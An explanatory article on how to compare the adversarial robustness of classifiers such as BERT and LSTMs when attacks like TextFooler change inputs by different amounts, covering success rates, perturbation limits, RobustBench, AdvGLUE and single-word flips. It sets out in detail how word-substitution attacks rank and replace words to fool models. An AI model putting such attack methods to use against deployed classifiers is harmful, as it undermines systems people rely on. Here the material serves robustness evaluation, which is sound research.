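# Comparing the robustness of two models when attacks change their inputs by different amounts

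## How a text classifier is attacked and what the results report

A text classifier is a program that assigns text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or real or fake for a news article. An adversarial attack searches for a small change to the text that makes the classifier give the wrong label. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes an open-source library of these attacks, gives an example in which the attack replaces "perfect" with "spotless" in a line praising an actor. The meaning stays the same, but the classifier's output changes from positive to negative. Researchers run such attacks on hundreds of texts and use the results as a measure of robustness, which is how well a model keeps giving right answers when its inputs are deliberately altered.

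Comparing two models in this way is difficult because an attack usually changes the more robust model's inputs more. Morris and colleagues tested two classifiers of IMDB film reviews with TextFooler, an attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. One classifier was an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes words one after another. The other was BERT, a larger network that Google trained on a large amount of general text and that researchers then adapt to a particular task. On a sample of 100 reviews, the attack succeeded every time against both models, replacing an average of 2.4% of the words for the LSTM and 7.2% for BERT. In a review of 215 words, the average length in this collection, that is about five words for the LSTM and fifteen for BERT. BERT therefore looks three times as robust when judged by the number of words changed, even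 though the attack's success rate was the same for both models.

### The basic measures

TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page of the library's documentation, contains a small run that shows how the usual figures fit together. An attack called DeepWordBug, which misspells words, went through 200 film reviews with an LSTM as its target. The LSTM labelled 157 of them correctly. The attack skipped the other 43, since there was nothing left to break, turned 128 of the 157 into errors and failed on the remaining 29. Write N for the number of test texts, C for the number that the model gets right unaltered, and S for the number of those that the attack turns into errors. Then:

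- clean accuracy = C / N = 157 / 200 = 78.5%
- after-attack accuracy = (C − S) / N = 29 / 200 = 14.5%
- attack success rate = S / C = 128 / 157 = 81.5%
- perturbation rate of a text = words replaced / words in the text, as a percentage

The attack success rate is the drop in accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, so any two of clean accuracy, after-attack accuracy and attack success rate determine the third. After-attack accuracy and attack success rate can still rank two models differently. Suppose an attack lowers one model's accuracy from 60% to 30% and another's from 90% to 36%. The second model is more accurate after the attack, but the attack turned 60% of its correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 50% of the first model's. Someone choosing a system to deploy will probably care more about after-attack accuracy, while someone studying the attack's effect separately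 from the model's original accuracy has reason to prefer the success rate.

Papers calculate "attack success rate" in different ways. *TextDecepter* (2020) defines it as clean accuracy minus after-attack accuracy. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) gives two formulas, one that divides the number of successful attacks by the size of the whole test set and another that divides it by the number of texts the model first got right. In its test of BERT on 100 short texts, the model got 48 right and TextFooler made it misclassify 45 of those. The success rate is 45% by the first formula and 93.75% by the second, which is the one the paper reports.

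When clean accuracy is low, the percentage is also based on few attacks. The same paper reports that RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, was perfectly resilient to one attack, but only seven texts were attacked. An attack that works on one text in three would fail seven times in a row about 6% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of resilience.

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines the perturbation rate by comparing the original and altered texts position by position and counting the places where the words differ. This works for attacks that only substitute words, since an inserted or deleted word would shift everything after it. Published rates are averages over many texts, but papers differ on which texts they include. Gidatkar and colleagues, for example, average over successful attacks only.

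Papers usually report two more quantities alongside these. The query count is the number of inputs the attack submits to the model during its search. Jin and colleagues present it as a measure of the attack's efficiency, while *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), a paper on protecting models, treats a higher count as a sign that the model is harder to attack. The semantic similarity score is an automatic estimate of how close two texts are in meaning. A separate network, most often Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A high score does not guarantee that a human reader would find the meaning intact. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues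 found that TextFooler often failed to preserve it.

All of this is still current practice. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) reports after-attack accuracy, words changed, similarity and queries for a new attack. The same comparison problem arises there, but between two attacks on one model rather than between two models. In the best case, the new attack cut a model's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while an older attack called BAE cut it to 27.6%. But the new attack changed just under twice as many words as BAE, so we can't tell from the two accuracies alone how much of the gain comes from a better search and how much from heavier editing.

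### How TextFooler works

TextFooler needs no knowledge of a model's internals. The attacker submits texts and receives the predicted label and a confidence score for each label. The attack first ranks the words, then makes a series of replacements.

In the ranking stage the attack deletes one word at a time, submits the shortened text and records how far the score of the correct label falls. For a text X with correct label Y, and with F_Y standing for the model's score for that label, the importance of a word w is

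I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w).

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, the attack ranks that word higher by adding the increase in the new label's score. It then removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them would make the text ungrammatical.

Much of the attack's success depends on this ranking. When Jin and colleagues picked the words at random instead and kept the share of replaced words the same, BERT's after-attack accuracy on short film reviews was 68.3% rather than 11.5%. Two attacks that change the same share of words can therefore lower accuracy by very different amounts.

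The replacement stage starts with the most important word. As candidates, the attack takes up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours in a collection of word embeddings built so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. It drops candidates that fall below a similarity threshold or are a different part of speech. It then substitutes each remaining candidate into the text in turn and computes the semantic similarity score of the resulting sentence. If the score is below a second threshold, the attack rejects the candidate. Otherwise, it submits the new text to the model.

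If the classifier mislabels at least one of these texts, the attack takes the one with the highest similarity score and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most, if any does, and moves on to the next word in the ranking. The attack fails if it runs out of words before it finds a text that the classifier mislabels.

Jin and colleagues include a review that reads, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the LSTM then gave the review the opposite label. The attack changed three of the twelve words, so the perturbation rate was 25%.

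The stopping rule makes the size of the change depend on the model. Suppose two models both label a review correctly with a score of 0.95, and the label flips once the score drops below 0.5. If each replacement lowers the first model's score by 0.25, the score goes to 0.70 and then 0.45, and the attack stops after two words. If each replacement lowers the second model's score by 0.12, the score goes to 0.83, 0.71, 0.59 and then 0.47, and the attack stops after four. Some other attacks limit the share of words they may replace (in the library of Morris and colleagues, the limit is 20% for a well-known genetic algorithm and 40% for BERT-Attack), but TextFooler has no such limit. Its perturbation rate, like its success rate, is a result of the run rather than being set in advance, and the two models are tested on different altered texts.

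The same procedure determines the query count. Ranking the words takes about one query per word for any model, and each word the attack then tries to replace takes up to 50 more. For film reviews of 20 words, ranking takes roughly 20 queries, and only the remaining queries depend on how soon the model makes a mistake.

The attack's similarity thresholds also affect the results. When Jin and colleagues switched off the sentence similarity check, the same BERT model's after-attack accuracy on the short film reviews fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, and the attack changed fewer words (14.8% instead of 16.7%) and made fewer queries (131 instead of 166). According to the notes in TextAttack's version of the attack, the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement is 0.7 in the paper but 0.5 in the released code. In TextAttack's version, the sentence check compares each new text with the text as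 altered so far rather than with the original, so small permitted changes can add up to a large one. Texts shorter than 15 words, such as the twelve-word review above, skip the check.

### Two comparisons from the original results

Jin and colleagues attacked three classifiers on 1,000 randomly chosen texts from each of several collections. The classifiers were BERT, the LSTM (which they call WordLSTM) and WordCNN, a convolutional network that processes three to five neighbouring words at a time. Two of the collections are enough to show how widely the results can vary. MR consists of film reviews averaging 20 words, and Fake News consists of articles averaging 885 words. The success rates in the table are calculated from the two accuracies using the formula above, and the other figures come from Jin and colleagues.

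| Texts and model | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Attack success rate | Words changed | Similarity score | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, WordCNN | 78.0% | 2.8% | 96.4% | 14.3% | 0.68 | 123 |
| MR, BERT | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 0.65 | 166 |
| Fake News, WordCNN | 96.7% | 15.9% | 83.6% | 11.0% | 0.82 | 3,367 |
| Fake News, WordLSTM | 94.0% | 16.4% | 82.6% | 10.1% | 0.80 | 3,343 |

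On the film reviews, BERT is more robust than WordCNN by every measure. It keeps more of its accuracy, and the attack succeeds against it less often despite changing more words, altering the meaning more and using a third more queries. We can therefore rank the two models without deciding how many points of accuracy a changed word is worth. The size of BERT's lead depends on the measure. The difference in words changed is tiny, since 14.3% and 16.7% of a 20-word review are 2.9 and 3.3 words. WordCNN lost 75.2 points of accuracy and BERT lost 74.5, so the two are nearly equal under the definition in *TextDecepter*. The difference is clearer in the number of reviews on which the attack failed, which was 28 of the 780 that WordCNN had classified correctly and 115 of the 860 that BERT had.

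On the Fake News articles, which model is more robust depends on the measure. WordLSTM has higher after-attack accuracy than WordCNN, 16.4% versus 15.9%, despite its lower clean accuracy, so the attack's success rate against it is necessarily lower, 82.6% versus 83.6%. But the attack changed more of the words in WordCNN's inputs, 11.0% versus 10.1%, or about 97 versus 89 words in an article of average length. It also used slightly more queries against WordCNN, 3,367 versus 3,343, so WordCNN is more robust by these two measures.

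The two measures of how much the text changed disagree for this pair of models, because WordLSTM's altered articles have fewer replaced words but the lower similarity score. Across all their text classification results, Jin and colleagues found that the two measures were closely related, with a straight line accounting for 94% of the variation.

A model can have both a good after-attack accuracy and a low average number of changed words if it is almost unbreakable on a minority of texts and easy to break on the rest. This pattern is likely to occur on the Fake News collection, since Jin and colleagues noticed that the attack could easily get a real article labelled fake, while the reverse was much harder. The articles that survive the attack are therefore probably mostly fake ones, for both models.

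These results don't show whether WordLSTM or WordCNN is better at spotting fake news under attack. The difference of half a percentage point is five articles out of 1,000, and chance in which articles were sampled can move a figure near 16% by a point or more. The differences in words and queries are also small. The results do show that the measures can disagree, and the table contains no rule for weighing one against another when they do.

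The problem matters in practice when the gaps are larger, as they are for the IMDB reviews. In the original results of Jin and colleagues, BERT's advantage over the LSTM was mainly in the attack's success rate, which was 85.0% for BERT and 99.7% for the LSTM. The attack changed similar shares of the words, 6.1% for BERT and 5.1% for the LSTM. When Morris and colleagues reran the attack, it succeeded every time on both models, but it changed 7.2% of the words for BERT and 2.4% for the LSTM. The two sets of figures need not match, because the rerun used separately trained models and 100 reviews instead of 1,000. But a reader who compared only success rates would conclude that BERT was more robust in the first study and no more robust in the second, while a reader who compared only the words changed would find a slight advantage in the first and a threefold one in the second.

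### Five ways of making the results comparable

Researchers have several ways to account for attacks that change two models' inputs by different amounts. The most direct is to set the same limit on the size of the changes for both models, or to test both on the same altered texts. Another is to let the attack run until it succeeds and compare how many words it had to change for each model. Researchers can also plot the share of texts that each model still classifies correctly against the size of change allowed, and compare the models over the whole range. Instead of the size of the changes, they can compare how many queries or how much computation the attacker needed for each model. They can also discard every altered text that a human reader would now label differently, and count only the remaining successes.

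## Giving both models the same limit or the same altered texts

To fix the conditions before the test, researchers can set a perturbation limit, attack each model separately within it, and count how many inputs each model still gets right. Alternatively, they can prepare one set of altered texts and give it to both models. A shared limit gives the attacker the same freedom against both models, but the two models may still receive different altered texts.

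### The argument for a shared limit

Suppose an attacker needs to replace two words of a film review to fool one model and four to fool another. Under a limit of three words, only the first model fails. Under a limit of five, both fail, and supporters of this approach count them as equal because users of both models get a wrong answer, even though the second takes more editing to fool.

This reasoning comes from computer security, where an evaluation starts with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to disprove or trivially false. An attacker with no restrictions could turn the input into something else. If the designers of a defence claim that it withstands changes up to a distance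 of 1.5, an attack that needs a distance of 2 may be useful to know about, but it doesn't refute that claim.

A shared limit doesn't require the same attack on both models. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing each defence with attacks designed for it by someone who knows how it works. They also recommend counting an input as a failure if any of the attacks succeeds on it. This avoids results such as "A is more robust against one attack and B against another", which they consider useless, particularly if one of the attacks is weak.

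Their guidelines also advise against comparing success rates for attacks with no limit, since such attacks should eventually succeed on every input. They recommend reporting the size of the change instead. TextFooler has no cap on the number of words it replaces, and when Morris and colleagues ran it on 100 IMDB reviews, it succeeded every time against both the LSTM and BERT. To compare how often the two models withstand the attack, someone would first have to choose a cap.

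### Fixed limits for images

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers at fixed limits. One of its rankings uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as "frog" and "ship". The attacker may change every pixel, but may not move any colour value by more than 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, written as ε = 8/255. For ImageNet, which has far more classes, the limit is 4/255.

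Write D(x, x′) for the largest change in any colour value between an image x and an altered version x′. The quantity that the leaderboard aims to measure is then:

after-attack accuracy at ε = the share of test images x for which the model correctly labels every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε

Checking every x′ takes too much computation for large networks, so the leaderboard relies on attacks. An attack that finds an error proves the model fails on that image, but a failed attack doesn't prove the image is safe. The published figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one.

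The standard test is AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) presented in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Two of the four are versions of projected gradient descent. They calculate how changing each pixel would affect the model's error, move the pixels in the direction that increases the error, pull back any value that has passed the limit, and repeat. The third looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake. The fourth uses only the model's outputs and queries the model up to 5,000 times per image. Each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed to break.

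Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10%. Those papers had also stated their limits, so stating a limit does little to make a robustness result reliable if the attack is weak.

Croce and colleagues try to keep this problem out of the leaderboard by excluding models that tend to defeat standard attacks without being more robust, such as those that randomise their answers. Some such models still get through. One model's paper reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and rerunning one of its four attacks from 30 starting points reduced it to 7.4%. The RobustBench website describes standard and tailored attacks as complementary and welcomes results from both.

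The leaderboard is still in use. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary models with all 186 models on the leaderboard that were trained to resist attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had an after-attack accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%, while the best ordinary model had a clean accuracy of 99.5%. Even with a fixed limit on what an attacker may do to an image, which of the two is more useful depends on how often attacks happen. If the ordinary model got every attacked image wrong and all mistakes were equally serious, it would still be the better choice as long as attackers altered fewer than about 7% of the images, because it would give more correct answers overall.

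### Choosing the value of the limit

The threat-model argument works only if there is a good reason for the chosen limit. Carlini and colleagues tell researchers to justify any such limit and note that the right restriction depends on the task. For a malware detector, it may not matter how much of a program the attacker rewrites, as long as the program still does its damage.

Croce and colleagues took their limits from earlier papers, which had set them so that no permitted change should alter the correct label. This doesn't seem to hold for every image at a limit of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a model that kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, then asked people to label the altered images that had fooled it. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of the attacked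 images no longer fit their original labels, so people would score about 90% on the same test.

This probably affects a robust model more than a fragile one. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier research in which altered images fooled people more easily when the attacked network had been trained to resist attacks. An attack can break a fragile model with changes that people barely notice, while some changes that break a robust model also make the image look like something else. If so, the leaderboard counts some reasonable answers as mistakes, mostly for the robust model, and understates that model's lead.

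Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, object to the same limit for another reason. They call it "unrealistically strong" because a simple program can spot the altered images. AutoAttack fooled their ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on every image, but a detector that looked for unusual frequency patterns caught all the altered images. It missed 53% of the images from DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change.

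But neither attack was designed to avoid the detector. By the standards of Carlini and colleagues, a fair test needs an attacker who knows about the detector and adjusts the images to evade it. The result shows that AutoAttack's usual images are conspicuous, but an attacker allowed to change pixels by 8/255 might still be able to make less conspicuous ones.

A limit that suits one group of models can also be useless for another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of image classifiers, found that AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without special training below 10% accuracy. The study used a milder combination of attacks for its main comparison, because a test that almost every model fails can't be used to rank them. Even when a limit is neither too weak nor too strong to separate two models, changing it can reverse their order.

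### Fixed limits for text

With text, researchers also have to decide what to limit. A cap of five replaced words lets the attacker change a quarter of a 20-word review but only about 2% of a 215-word one. A percentage cap adjusts for length, but it lets the attacker replace many more words in a long text. Neither cap accounts for how much each replacement changes the meaning, so researchers often also require a minimum semantic similarity score.

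Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, combined these restrictions to compare methods of protecting BERT. Earlier papers had tested such methods with different synonym lists, caps and numbers of queries, so their results weren't comparable. Li and colleagues ran TextFooler and two similar attacks, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, under four shared limits:

- **Words replaced:** at most 30% on AG News, a collection of news texts averaging 44 words, and 10% on IMDB reviews, which average 208 words. That is about 13 and 21 words.
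- **Similarity:** a score of at least 0.84 between the original and the altered text.
- **Candidates:** at most 50 possible replacements for each word.
- **Queries:** at most 50 times the number of words in the text, or about 2,200 for an average AG News text and 10,400 for an average IMDB review.

The researchers chose the number of candidates by raising it step by step and watching BERT's after-attack accuracy fall. Beyond 50, extra candidates made little difference. They chose the caps on replaced words the same way, and also to rule out attacks so heavy that no defence could resist them. These are sensible reasons for a benchmark, but they don't quite support the threat-model argument, because nobody has shown that a real attacker would stop after changing 10% of a review.

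The shared limits did reveal large differences. On AG News, unprotected BERT kept 19.1% accuracy under TextFooler, while BERT trained with FreeLB++, a method from Li and colleagues, kept 51.5%. The ranking still depended on the attack. RanMASK, which hides random words from the model, did worse than FreeLB++ under TextFooler, with 37.9%, but better under BERT-Attack, with 49.5% versus 41.8%. If we count a text as lost when any of the three attacks succeeds on it, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, we can conclude only that FreeLB++ kept at most 41.8% and RanMASK at most 37.9%, so either could rank higher.

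Equal limits can also hide a large difference in how well the attack works. SAFER, another of the methods, classifies many randomly altered copies of each text and combines the results. With the same network and the same limits, its accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% when it averaged the copies' scores and 78.6% when it took a vote among their predictions. Voting makes the output scores very close to 0 or 1, so they often don't show whether a replacement has brought TextFooler closer to success, and TextFooler stops trying to replace that word. Li and colleagues warn that comparing voting methods with other methods may therefore be unfair. Someone who favours fixed limits would reply that researchers should use a better attack under the same limits, as with AutoAttack on images, but Li and colleagues found no effective attack on voting methods in the literature.

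Defenses that train the model on a list of synonyms work much better if the attacker uses the same list. One such method, DNE, kept 44.9% accuracy under TextFooler when it had the attacker's list and 28.7% when it had a different one. Li and colleagues gave defenders a different list in their main comparison because defenders can't control which synonyms an attacker will use in practice.

Even with all these limits, TextFooler stops at its first success, so it may change three words for one model and twelve for another. Under the threat-model argument, this difference doesn't matter because the limits allow both changes. Researchers who want the changes to be equal need to give both models the same altered texts.

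### One set of altered texts for every model

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a shared set of this kind, AdvGLUE. They started from five language tasks, including labelling film reviews as positive or negative and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. An automatic attack needs a model to search against, so they used BERT, its relative RoBERTa, and a combination of several RoBERTa models as stand-ins, or surrogates.

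Wang and colleagues then kept only the altered texts that fooled all three surrogates, and dropped texts from word-replacement attacks if more than 15% of the words had changed. Five people labelled each remaining text, and it was kept if at least four of them chose the original label. Few texts passed every filter. On film reviews, TextFooler's average success rate against the surrogates was 95.4% before filtering and 9.0% after it. Wang and colleagues also added human-written examples and texts with distracting additions, such as random web links. The final test set has 4,978 items.

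The table shows average scores over the five tasks, for the original test collection, GLUE, and for AdvGLUE.

| Model | Original texts | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 |

ELECTRA has the best score on the original texts and the second worst on AdvGLUE. Since every model received the same texts, differences in the number of changed words can't explain its drop in rank. A shared set also saves work, because people need to check each text only once, however many models researchers test on it. Wang and colleagues keep the test items hidden so that developers can't train on them.

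The problem is that the texts aren't equally hard for every model. The BERT and RoBERTa models in the table were trained separately from the surrogates but have the same designs, and every automatically altered text had to fool both designs to get into the set. BERT scores below random guessing on all five tasks, largely because the texts were chosen for fooling BERT, so its scores don't measure its robustness in general. T5, ALBERT and DeBERTa may have done better because they are more robust, or because nobody searched for their particular weaknesses.

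Wang and colleagues respond that the altered texts also work on other designs, and point out that ELECTRA scored even lower than RoBERTa. This is good evidence that differing from the surrogates isn't enough to protect a model. But ELECTRA's low average comes from only two of the five tasks, both of which involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. The two models score about the same on film reviews (58.6% for ELECTRA and 58.5% for RoBERTa), and ELECTRA scores higher on the other two tasks. The comparison also doesn't show how much of DeBERTa's lead comes from the choice of surrogates. Someone could test this by attacking DeBERTa and ALBERT to build a second set of altered texts, then checking whether the models rank in the same order.

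Research on images suggests that the choice of surrogate can matter a great deal. Croce and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network usually fooled others too, but images made to fool a robust network often failed to fool an ordinary one. If researchers attacked the more robust of two models and gave the resulting images to both, the ordinary model might do well on them, even though a direct attack within the same limit would fool it almost every time.

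A shared set of altered texts therefore doesn't measure how robust either model is to an attacker who targets it directly. Carlini and colleagues expect attacks built against another model to succeed less often than attacks with full access to the model being tested, and they take the opposite result as a sign that something is wrong with the full-access attack. A score on a shared set will usually overstate a model's robustness, and it may do so more for one model than for the other.

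A shared set of altered texts does fit one threat model. Some attackers can't query the model they want to fool, so they prepare their texts on a surrogate model of their own and hope that the texts also fool the target. Performance on a shared set is the right measure against such attackers, provided that they would plausibly use the surrogate that produced it.

Researchers can avoid choosing a surrogate by altering texts at random. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, misspelled, deleted, repeated and reordered words, or replaced them with synonyms, without searching for changes that would fool a particular model. They tested BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELMo. On a task of sorting questions by type, ELMo had the lowest score on the original texts, 84.8 compared with 90.4 for BERT. After random synonym replacement, ELMo had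 the highest score, 75.1, and BERT had the lowest, 65.7. The scores after replacement come from only 200 questions, so ELMo's two-point lead over RoBERTa could easily be due to chance, but its lead over BERT is less likely to be.

Moradi and Samwald argue that noise of this kind is closer to what a deployed system will encounter, since adversarial changes are worst cases that rarely occur by accident. Random noise is therefore a reasonable way to compare two models that will face careless typists, but it is a poor way to predict how they will perform against an attacker who searches for mistakes. For example, Jin and colleagues tried a random-word version of TextFooler, and it did far less damage to BERT than the original. Rare failures are even harder to find by chance. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have just under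 a 0.1% chance of finding the fault, while an attacker who looks for it might find it quickly.

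## Counting how many words had to change

Researchers can let an attack run until the model makes a mistake, then count the words the attack replaced, rather than fixing the size of the change before the test. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) reason in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* that a model is more robust if an attack must replace a larger share of the words to fool it.

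*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) defines a robustness radius for a text that a model labels correctly, given a list of permitted replacements for each word. A number r is a robustness radius if replacing r or fewer words with permitted ones never makes the model err. If R is the largest such number, the smallest successful perturbation is R + 1 words. An attack that fools the model by replacing k words proves that R is less than k, but fewer than k words might have been enough, because attacks often replace more words than they need to.

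Counting changed words means nobody has to choose a shared limit, and it shows differences that a generous limit would hide. Each extra replacement also gives a human reader another chance to notice something odd.

Counting changed words is most useful when an attack defeats two models equally often. When Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 IMDB reviews, after-attack accuracy was 0.0% for WordCNN and 0.3% for WordLSTM, so the attack's success rates were nearly the same. But the attack replaced 3.5% of the words for WordCNN and 5.1% for WordLSTM, or about 7.5 and 11 words in a review of average length. It also needed more queries against WordLSTM (666 compared with 524) and altered the meaning slightly more. The attack failed on only three reviews, all with WordLSTM, so both averages cover nearly every review that the models had classified correctly. This is good evidence that WordLSTM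 was harder for TextFooler to fool.

### Number or percentage

In the same results, whether short or long reviews took more editing depends on whether we count the percentage of words replaced or the number. For WordCNN, TextFooler replaced 14.3% of the words in the short MR reviews and 3.5% in the long IMDB reviews. In texts of average length, that is about 3 words out of 20 and 7.5 words out of 215.

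For a single text, the choice makes no difference to which of two models comes out ahead, since both counts are divided by the same length. It can make a difference to averages over texts of different lengths. Suppose an attack fools two models on the same two texts:

| | 10-word text | 200-word text | Average number | Average percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1 word (10%) | 10 words (5%) | 5.5 | 7.5% |
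| Model Q | 3 words (30%) | 6 words (3%) | 4.5 | 16.5% |

On average, attacks had to change more words to fool Model P but a larger percentage of the words to fool Model Q. The average number depends mostly on long texts, where many words can be changed, while the average percentage depends mostly on short texts, where each word is a large share of the total. In a 20-word review, for example, each replacement adds five percentage points.

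Readers also can't convert exactly between the average percentage of words replaced and the average number. Yang and colleagues report that their attack replaced an average of 2.87% of the words in IMDB reviews to fool BERT. Multiplying that by the average review length of 215 words gives 6.2 words, but they report an average of 4.5. The multiplication gives too high a figure if longer reviews need a smaller percentage of replacements, or if the reviews on which the attack succeeded were shorter than average.

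Percentage limits also have to be rounded to whole words. The TextAttack library's *max words perturbed* setting, which caps how many words an attack can change, rounds up. A 10% cap on a 12-word review therefore allows two replacements, which is 17% of the text.

A third option is to count altered texts instead of altered words. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) calculates a certified radius, a number of word edits that is guaranteed, with 95% confidence, not to change a model's output. The method deletes most of the words at random, classifies what remains, repeats this thousands of times and takes the most common label. The larger that label's lead, the larger the certified radius. The median radius was two words both for AG News, where texts average 38 words, and for IMDB, where they average 231. Two words are about 5% of an average AG News text and less than 1% of an average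 IMDB text, so AG News ranks higher by percentage. However, the guarantee covers about 70 times as many altered texts for IMDB, because a longer text offers more places to make two edits.

The equal medians don't show that the two tasks are equally hard to attack, either. Under Huang and colleagues' formula, the radius can't exceed three words at the 80% deletion rate they used for AG News, or six at the 90% rate they used for IMDB.

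### Words that matter more than others

Whichever unit researchers choose, a plain count gives every word the same weight. Changing "totally" to "fully" in a review doesn't affect its verdict, but changing "not" to "now" in "the ending is not convincing" reverses it. Both count as one-word changes, though a model is right to switch its label after the second.

Huang and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity to single words such as "not" may explain why their method reduced accuracy most on film reviews. Clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.3% on IMDB, but by less than one percentage point on spam detection. TextFooler avoids part of the problem because the stop words it leaves alone include "none".

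A word's position can matter too. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) found that recurrent networks, which include the LSTM, were less robust to changes in the first words of a sentence, while convolutional networks were not. Replacing three words near the start of a text may therefore be as severe as replacing three near the end for one model, but very different in severity for another.

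Some word replacements change a text more than others, and one way to account for this is to measure how far each replacement is from the original word. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* uses the distance between the two words' embeddings, so a near-synonym counts as a smaller change than an unrelated word. But the result then depends on the embeddings, and words with opposite meanings can lie close together unless the embeddings were built to keep them apart.

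Researchers can also leave unimportant words out of the count. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does this when certifying the answers of large language models. A language model ranks the input words by importance, and the method keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked ones. The certified radius is the number of those words that an attacker can change without changing the answer. This stops filler words from inflating the text's length, though the remaining words still count equally. The guarantee covers only the shortened text. If an attacker edits the full text, changing even a minor word could affect which words the method keeps.

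### How many single words can fool the model

Counting replaced words can't show which of two models is more robust on texts where changing one word is enough to fool either, and such texts are common. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) attacked BERT on film reviews from the MR dataset in *Single Word Change is All You Need*. They found that 49% of the successful examples from the TextFooler attack changed a single word, as did 66% of those from another attack, CLARE. They therefore measure how many different one-word changes would fool the model.

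Take the training texts that a classifier labels correctly, and take every word in its vocabulary. For each pair of a text and a word, put the word in place of each word of the text in turn. The pair counts as a flip if at least one of these substitutions makes the classifier err. Then:

- κ(w), the flip capability of a word w = the share of texts that w can flip
- ρ, the classifier's robustness to single-word changes = the share of all text-word pairs that are not flips

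If the pairs form a table with a row for each text and a column for each word, κ(w) is the share of flips in one column and ρ is the share of non-flips in the whole table. It follows that

ρ = 1 − the average of κ(w) over the vocabulary.

Xu and colleagues calculated both measures exactly for BERT by testing every substitution, which took 197 hours for AG News and 115 hours for MR on one graphics processor. ρ was 90.9% for AG News and 83.8% for MR, so an average word could flip 9.1% of the news texts and 16.2% of the reviews. On MR, 95% of the vocabulary could flip at least 12.4% of the reviews, while the most powerful 0.1%, about 30 words, could flip as many as 49.4%. On AG News, these figures were 6.5% and 38.7%.

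Chandler (2025) writes in *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, an MIT news article about this work, that one-tenth of 1% of the vocabulary accounts for almost half of all reversals in some applications. That is a much stronger claim, and the results don't support it. Even if 30 words could flip every review in MR, they would account for only about 0.6% of the flips, because the other 30,000 or so words can each flip some reviews too.

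The main weakness of ρ is that it ignores meaning. Replacing "good" with "awful" counts as a flip, although the classifier should change its answer. Even a perfect sentiment classifier would therefore score below 100%. The lower value for film reviews may partly reflect how easily one word can change a reviewer's verdict. Comparing two models on the same texts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a model that ignored words such as "awful" would have a higher ρ.

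ρ can also disagree with the attack success rate, because a success requires only one word that works. Imagine ten texts and a vocabulary of 100 words. If exactly one word flips each text, ρ is 99%, yet an attacker who tries every word succeeds on all ten. If all 100 words flip one text and none flips the others, ρ is only 90%, but the attacker succeeds once.

Xu and colleagues found a disagreement of this kind with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on MR. Further training on randomly altered reviews raised ρ on the test set from 72.7% to 78.1%, but it also raised the success rate of their own one-word attack from 73.2% to 92.2%. The extra training reduced the number of words that could flip a typical review, but left more reviews open to at least one change that the attack could find and use. Part of the difference may come from the attack's similarity check, which ρ lacks. These values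 of ρ are also estimates from a faster search that can miss some flips. The success rate is more informative about a determined attacker, while ρ is more informative about one who can try only a few words or who wants one word that works on many texts.

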